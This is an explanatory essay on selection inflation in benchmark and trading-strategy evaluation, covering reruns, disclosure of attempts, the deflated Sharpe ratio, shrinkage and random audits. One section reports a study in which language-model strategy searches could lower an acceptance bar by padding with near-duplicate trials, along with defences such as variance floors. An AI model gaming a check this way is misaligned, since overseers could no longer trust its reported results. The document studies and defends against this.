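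One explanation is that competing models are often alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that many models make similar predictions on the same images, and proved that this similarity limits how far reusing a test set can mislead. Similar models tend to get lucky or unlucky together, so picking the best of them inflates the result less. If the accuracies of the 1,000 ImageNet models had a correlation of 0.9, the inflation would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 points. Another explanation is that the models differed in quality, often by much more than the noise.

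Neither explanation is very reassuring for small benchmarks. On a test of 100 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best of ten equally good, independent models would on average score seven points too high. All three studies also predate current language models, whose training data may contain the test questions.

Testing on new questions of the same kind can't reveal every form of gaming either. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) analyses a developer that knows which tasks count towards a score but has never seen the questions. The developer still has a reason to specialise in those tasks and neglect others. Its scores would stay about the same on new questions about those tasks, but it might perform poorly on others.

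### Tails and spread

In their appendix, You and colleagues claim that more attempts make reports more variable, which requires gains with a heavy tail. Luck with voters on Chatbot Arena probably doesn't have one, because a score based on thousands of votes, like an average over many test questions, is close to normally distributed. As a result, if every company tested 50 identical variants instead of one and published only the best score, the standard deviation of the published scores would fall from 6.3 to about 2.9 points.

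Unequal searching is a better candidate on Chatbot Arena. Suppose that half of the companies test 27 identical variants and half test one, with 3,000 votes for each variant. The standard deviation of the published scores is then about 8.1 points, compared with 6.3 if every company tested one. The variance is 60 per cent higher, even though the random error in each variant's score is no larger than usual. This calculation assumes that companies publish their best variant and that no new votes have arrived, but Singh and colleagues did observe companies testing unequal numbers of variants.

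Luck that affects a whole training run could be distributed differently, but it need not produce a heavy tail of unusually good results. An unlucky seed sometimes makes training fail, which creates a long tail of bad results. A few more attempts are then enough to avoid the failures, so the best result varies less from one team to the next.

The 2020 study of BERT comes close to measuring how the spread changes with K, because it estimated the standard deviation of the best score as well as its average, but it calculated both from a fixed set of runs. The best of many draws from that set can't exceed the best run in it, so the estimated spread must eventually shrink as K grows, even if the true distribution has a heavy tail. The data can be informative about small searches, but not about rare results that didn't occur in hundreds of runs.

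The distribution of real differences between variants is even less clear. The live test on Chatbot Arena included only one pair of different variants, which is not enough to show its shape. Lovén and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32, but measured average calibration, not the spread of reported gains between claimants.

The appendix predicts that reported gains vary more between claimants as each makes more attempts, but none of these studies measures this. None shows that claimants search more because evaluators are overloaded, either. A direct test would need many claimants, a known number of attempts for each, and a fresh measurement of every published result. The Chatbot Arena organisers are well placed to run one. They could compare each published model's score before release with its score from later votes alone, and check whether the gap grows, and varies more, with the number of private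 variants.

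## Reruns, disclosure and statistical corrections

One kind of rerun is to collect fresh votes on a model that a company has already chosen to publish, as Chatbot Arena does. The winner's original score is T + e, where T is the variant's true value and e is luck. Selection makes e positive on average. A rerun gives T + e′. The new luck, e′, played no part in the choice, so it averages zero regardless of how many attempts the claimant made or how heavy-tailed the luck is, and the evaluator doesn't need to know either.

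Reanalysing the data used to select the best result doesn't remove the inflation, because the chance variation that favoured that result is still in the data. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading strategies, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. (The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of its returns.) The paper states that its resampling-based interval doesn't account for the breadth of the search, and that its held-out data protect against look-ahead but not against selection inflation.

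In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) object to testing on held-out data in general, because the method ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. The objection is fair if the researcher had access to the held-out data all along, but it goes too far if the researcher used the data only once, after choosing a strategy. Bailey and colleagues praise the analysts Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that in six months they would publish its results on market data that did not yet exist.

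### What a rerun costs and where it fails

A rerun removes mean inflation but adds its own measurement error. If every team reports the best of 100 worthless prompts and luck is normally distributed, the reported scores have a standard deviation of 0.43 points, while single reruns of the winning prompts have a standard deviation of 1 point. With normal luck and equal searching, one rerun per team therefore makes the teams harder to rank than the inflated scores did. Each team needs an average of six reruns to do better. If gains instead follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, a single rerun lowers the variance from 18.2 to 0.75. A rerun also removes the effect of unequal searching. If half the teams make one attempt and half make 1,000, all with normal luck, it lowers the variance from 3.19 to 1.

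Reruns help less if their results are also selected. If a team reruns its ten best prompts and reports the highest new score, that score will still be 1.5 points too high on average. A journal also inflates results if it publishes only claims whose rerun shows a gain of at least one point. Worthless claims then pass 16 per cent of the time, and those that pass show an average rerun gain of 1.5 points. To avoid this, the claimant has to name one variant in advance, and somebody has to publish the rerun whatever the result.

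Only the best run needs to be repeated, so a rerun after a search of 100 runs adds 1 per cent to the computation. However, the evaluator often has to do the rerun and may lack the data or the hardware. You et al. suggest that venues ask authors to name one primary claim and attach a plan for verifying it, since reviewers can't properly check ten loosely connected claims. They also propose automated "variance audits", which flag results that depend on a few favourable runs.

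A rerun can't reveal an error that both measurements share, such as one caused by a judge's stable preferences in the system Wahi described. It can also differ from the original for reasons other than luck. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), a trading strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtest engines, the programs that simulate how it would have performed in the past, even if it has passed every correction for multiple testing. A disappointing rerun on different software therefore doesn't prove that the original result was a lucky selection.

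### Estimating r from many reruns

Rerunning many claims can also show how noisy a field is. Let Y be the gain a claimant reported and Y′ the gain in the rerun. You et al. suggest using the variance of Y′ across papers to estimate Var(T), and the variance of Y − Y′ to estimate Var(Δ). Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the noise-to-signal ratio, r. The average of Y − Y′ estimates mean inflation.

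You and colleagues call this method imperfect, and noise in the rerun is one reason. If the rerun has its own independent error with variance N, both estimates are too high by N:

estimated r = (Var(Δ) + N) ÷ (Var(T) + N)

This pulls the estimate of r towards 1. If N is as large as Var(T), a true r of 5 is estimated as 3, and a true r of 0.2 is estimated as 0.6. Noisy fields therefore seem more reliable than they are, and reliable fields seem less reliable.

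A different calculation, which is not in their paper, avoids the bias. If the errors in Y and Y′ are independent of each other and of true value, the covariance of Y and Y′ is Var(T), so

r = Var(Y) ÷ Cov(Y, Y′) − 1

In the example with a true r of 5, Var(Y) is six times Var(T), and the formula gives 5. If the errors may be related to the true value, evaluators can instead rerun each claim twice. They can then calculate N as half the variance of the difference between the two reruns and subtract it from both estimates.

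Rerunning only high-scoring claims also lowers the estimate of r, because choosing claims by score removes much of the variation in their errors. If T and Δ are normal, r is 5 and evaluators rerun only the quarter of claims with the highest scores, even perfectly accurate reruns give an estimate of 2.1 for r. An audit of accepted papers can therefore make a noisy field look better than it is. A fair estimate needs a random sample of all submissions.

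### Disclosing the attempts

When claimants disclose how many attempts they made, the evaluator can calculate the expected inflation in each claimant's score. Subtracting it removes all the mean inflation and the part of gaming variance that comes from unequal searching. In the example with normally distributed luck, this lowers the variance from 3.19 to 0.56. The remaining variance comes from luck that the evaluator can't predict from the number of attempts.

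Bailey and colleagues say that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. Even an analyst willing to report the number may forget some abandoned configurations. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies found by language models, takes its count of attempts from a ledger in which the software records every distinct strategy the search evaluates. Such a ledger is easy to keep when one program runs the whole search, but much harder when several people try things by hand over months.

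Reporting the score of every attempt is more useful than reporting only the number of attempts, because the size of the correction also depends on how much the scores vary.

### Subtracting the expected best

The usual correction in finance starts from an approximation that Bailey and colleagues derive for the best of K independent standard normal results:

expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(K × e))

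Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, e is the base of natural logarithms, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 100 trials,

0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 ≈ 2.53

The exact value is 2.51, so the approximation is good enough for most purposes.

With one year of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about one, so the best of 100 such strategies will have a ratio of about 2.53. With five years, that falls to 2.53/√5, or 1.13. Bailey and colleagues therefore calculate that a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent configurations. With more, the best is almost certain to reach a ratio of one even if all of them are worthless. By the same formula, trying 100 configurations requires 6.4 years of data.

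Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, made the expected best part of a test. If V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials and n the number of returns, then

SR₀ = √V × expected best

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR²/4))

The denominator adjusts for lopsided returns (skewness) and for extreme ones (kurtosis).

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, or 1,260 trading days, and is the best of 100 tried. Its daily ratio is 0.0945. If V reflects only luck, √V is about 0.028 and SR₀ is 0.0713. With normal returns (skewness 0, kurtosis 3), the deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(0.82), or 0.79. If the analyst had tried only this strategy and compared it with zero, the result would be 0.9996. Changing the skewness to −1 and the kurtosis to 10 lowers the deflated ratio only from 0.79 to 0.78, so the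 number of trials matters far more here than the shape of the returns.

The 0.79 is the chance that a single strategy with a true ratio of SR₀ would have scored lower than this one did, not the probability that the strategy works. Requiring 0.95 is much stricter than it sounds, because the winner must score 1.645 standard errors above the expected best score among 100 worthless strategies. If the trials are independent, only about one in 700 searches of this kind would produce such a winner.

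### When the correction is too large or too small

The expected best in this formula assumes that luck is normally distributed across trials. The skewness and kurtosis terms don't relax this assumption, because they describe the winning strategy's returns. The assumption is reasonable for a Sharpe ratio, which averages over many days. But for Pareto gains with exponent 3, the expected best of 100 attempts is 4.8 units above the average attempt, and the formula subtracts only 2.2. Over half of the mean inflation would remain, along with all the gaming variance among claimants who search equally hard.

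If trials are correlated, the formula subtracts too much. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds the main independent patterns in a set of data.

The correction is also too large when some attempts are truly better than others. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, points out that subtracting the expected best is right if all strategies are equally good, but that an analyst could then use their average instead. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, where quality and error each had a variance of one, the winner scored 3.55, of which 1.77 was real quality. Subtracting the expected best of 100 errors, 2.51, leaves 1.04. If the analyst estimates the spread from the scores, which also reflect differences in quality, the correction is about 3.55 and leaves nothing.

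Pav compares this method with several others, including the James–Stein estimator, which moves the winner part of the way back to the average of all attempts:

estimate = average + s × (winner − average)

s = 1 − (K − 2) × W ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the average)

W is again the variance of the error, and s is zero if the formula gives a negative value. In the example, the squared deviations add up to about 198, so s is 1 − 98/198, or 0.505. The estimate is 1.79, close to the real value of 1.77. If the attempts differ only by luck, s is close to zero and the winner's estimate is near the average, so shrinkage removes most of the gaming variance as well.

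In simulations with 10, 100 and 1,000 strategies, Pav found that James–Stein shrinkage had almost no bias and the smallest errors when true quality was normally distributed. When half the strategies were good and half were bad, subtracting the expected best did better. Pav warns that the simulations cover only a handful of cases. Shrinkage also requires every attempt's score, not just the number of attempts.

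No correction can make up for too little data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applied the deflated Sharpe ratio to strategies with 139 days of test data, after 545 recorded trials. SR₀, the highest Sharpe ratio expected by chance from that many trials, was 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year. Pav expects true ratios to be no higher than about 2.5 per year, so even an excellent strategy would probably have failed this test.

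### Padding the record

Claimants who know the correction can try to make it smaller. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied language models that propose trading strategies, test them on past data and revise them. The software recalculates the threshold SR₀, which Gençay calls the bar, after every trial and accepts a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio is higher.

A search can lower the bar by adding mediocre trials. A trial exactly at the average leaves the sum of squared deviations unchanged but increases the number of trials, so the variance falls by a factor of (K − 1)/K. The standard deviation then falls by a fraction of about 1/(2K), while the expected best rises by only about 1/(2K ln K). Taking both together, the bar falls by a fraction of roughly

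(1/(2K)) × (1 − 1/ln K)

If a search with 30 trials adds another 30 whose results all equal the average, the expected best, measured in standard deviations, rises by 13 per cent, but the standard deviation falls by 30 per cent. The bar therefore falls by about a fifth, even though the number of trials has doubled.

Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches. The bar fell in every search that was still running when the padding began, by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Two defences helped:

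- A variance floor is a minimum value for V, fixed in advance. Gençay set it at 0.12, based on earlier searches. It reduced the median fall to 0.05.
- A bar that can rise but never fall removes the gain from padding completely, though it leaves a mild incentive to add harmless filler instead of exploring.

This experiment shows that padding works, but it doesn't establish that language models pad on purpose. When the model could see the bar, 69 per cent of its trials were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65 per cent when it couldn't. That difference is weak evidence of intent, because each condition had only three searches. The difference disappeared when the bar couldn't fall.

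Gençay counts every trial during the search and reports the effective number of independent trials afterwards. By one of Gençay's measures, 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. A search could also exploit a count of independent trials alone, because near-copies would reduce both the effective number of trials and their variance.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* avoids the problem by calculating V from the length of the data instead of the spread of the trials, so padding can only raise the bar. Padding also backfires under James–Stein, because it raises K without changing the squared deviations, which increases shrinkage. But a deliberately terrible attempt reduces shrinkage there. In the example above, adding one with a score of −20 would raise the winner's estimate from 1.79 to 2.9. *What survives honest evaluation?* excludes such planted cases from its ledger, which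 requires someone to decide which attempts were genuine.

With the bar and its variance floor in place, 36 of Gençay's 37 searches ended with a report that no strategy could be certified, while all 16 searches without a bar ended with a reported strategy. Later data did not clearly show a profit in any case. However, the bar does not hold false positives to a fixed rate. If luck were normally distributed and 100 trials were independent, the best of 100 worthless strategies would exceed a bar set at its expected value about 44 per cent of the time. The best of eight independent trials would exceed that same bar about 4 per cent of the time, which is closer to what Gençay observed. The study contained no strategy known to be good, so it can't show how many real discoveries the bar would reject.

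### How much checking a target requires

Evaluators can instead fix the reliability they want and work out how many claims to check. Solving the formula for truth-coupling for q gives Corollary 4.2 of You and colleagues, which they call a coupling budget:

q ≥ 1 − √((ρ_min⁻² − 1)/r)

where ρ_min is the lowest acceptable correlation between scores and true value. For a target of 0.9, ρ_min⁻² − 1 is 0.235. With r = 1, its square root is 0.48, so evaluators must check 52 per cent of claims.

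The formula averages checked and unchecked scores, so the table also gives the rate when each claim is either checked or not. It gives this rate first for evaluators who take unchecked scores at face value, then for evaluators who divide them by 1 + r. The last two columns apply if evaluators know the mean inflation and subtract it.

| r | Corollary 4.2 | Checked or not, face value | Checked or not, discounted |
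|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 77% | 62% |
| 5.2 | 79% | 95% | 77% |
| 113 | 95% | 99.8% | 81% |

If r is 1 when each claimant makes one attempt, it rises to 5.2 with ten attempts and to 113 with 1,000 when luck follows a Pareto distribution. When luck is normally distributed, r falls below 0.235 with 100 attempts, and evaluators who know the mean inflation could reach the target without checking anything.

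The venue in the earlier example receives 1,000 claims and has 10,000 hours of expert time. Checking on this scale would take about 20,600 hours at r = 1 and 38,200 at r = 113, even by the published formula. Discounting unchecked scores takes almost no extra time and never requires checking more than 81 per cent, but it requires a good estimate of r.

### Random audits with penalties

If a check only removes the part of a claimed gain that came from luck, the claimant loses that part and nothing more. You et al. argue that auditing a random sample of accepted papers could deter gaming even at a low rate, because gains that don't survive the audit would become liabilities. They don't say how low the rate could be, but extending the earlier model of the claimant's choice gives an answer.

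Let a be the chance of an audit, v the value to the claimant of a unit of reported gain, and P the penalty for each unit that the audit fails to confirm. If the gain is pure luck, another unit is worth

v(1 − a) − aP

This is negative if a is greater than v/(v + P), whatever the distribution of luck. If the penalty is four times the benefit, auditing just over 20 per cent of claims is enough to make searching for luck unprofitable; if it is nine times the benefit, just over 10 per cent is enough. Without a penalty, audits deter much less searching. In the earlier example with exponential gains, auditing 20 per cent of claims would only reduce the number of attempts from 1,000 to 800.

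Suppose such audits lead claimants with Pareto gains to make one attempt instead of 1,000. By the published formula, r falls from 113 to 1 and truth-coupling at q = 0.2 rises from 0.12 to 0.78. That would still be below the target of 0.9, because a single attempt still involves luck. With normally distributed luck, equal searching and a correction for mean inflation, deterrence would lower truth-coupling from 0.96 to 0.78.

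Audits deter only if the penalty is real. You et al. recommend publishing audit results as addenda to keep the process "corrective rather than punitive", which is hard to reconcile with their argument about deterrence. A published correction may hurt an author's reputation, but it is unclear how much. If an accepted paper secures a job and the worst a conference can do is cancel out that benefit, the penalty P equals the benefit v, and the audit rate has to exceed 50 per cent.

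Audits must also be unpredictable, because claimants who know which claims will be audited need to be careful only with those. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, prove a similar result for a player who practises against an opponent that learns. If the player decides when to stop practising solely from results the opponent also sees, the opponent can adapt just before the game that counts. No such stopping rule can be reliable, so the player needs some private randomness. A venue could similarly choose its audits at random after authors have submitted their final results.

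Finally, the audit must distinguish a claimant who reported a lucky result after many attempts from one whose rerun was unlucky. Suppose luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the venue sets its threshold to wrongly penalise 5 per cent of claimants who made a single attempt. It would catch only 56 per cent of those who reported the best of 100 worthless variants if it used one rerun, but about 94 per cent if it used the average of ten.

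If part of a gain is real, claimants still have a reason to search, and they can protect themselves by rerunning their best attempt and reporting the new score. That would be a good outcome because the published result would have no selection bias.

### Burdens, rituals and hidden attempts

Compute-heavy checks may put poorly funded groups at a disadvantage, as You and colleagues acknowledge. If a venue requires five seeds for every result, as it might in reinforcement learning, a group that can afford one training run needs five times its budget, while the added expense is small for a company that already makes 1,000 runs. You and colleagues call for cheap tests, shared computing and common audit tools so that authors don't have to own large machines. Venues could also pay for the reruns themselves. Leaving things as they are also disadvantages some researchers, since evaluators who don't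 know K are hardest on honest claimants who made only one attempt.

Checks can also become a formality. At NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, organisers tested a language-model assistant that helped authors with a checklist. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could pass its checks with made-up justifications, and You and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning. They argue that a venue should ask for things it can run, such as code that produces logs, rather than a paragraph of explanation. This is better, but Gençay's padding result shows that a completely accurate log can still make the formula that uses it give a wrong result.

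A more basic problem with disclosure is that a claimant can leave attempts out of the log. Gençay's software can recompute every decision from a saved log and detect whether the log was doctored, but it can't detect trials run on another computer. A claimant could search privately, enter the winner as the first trial in a new log and receive almost no correction. Conferences could require authors to run everything on a monitored system, but this would be intrusive and many companies would refuse. An independent rerun remains unbiased however many attempts the claimant hid, so a venue that doubts the reported counts would do better to use its limited hours on reruns than on inspecting logs.
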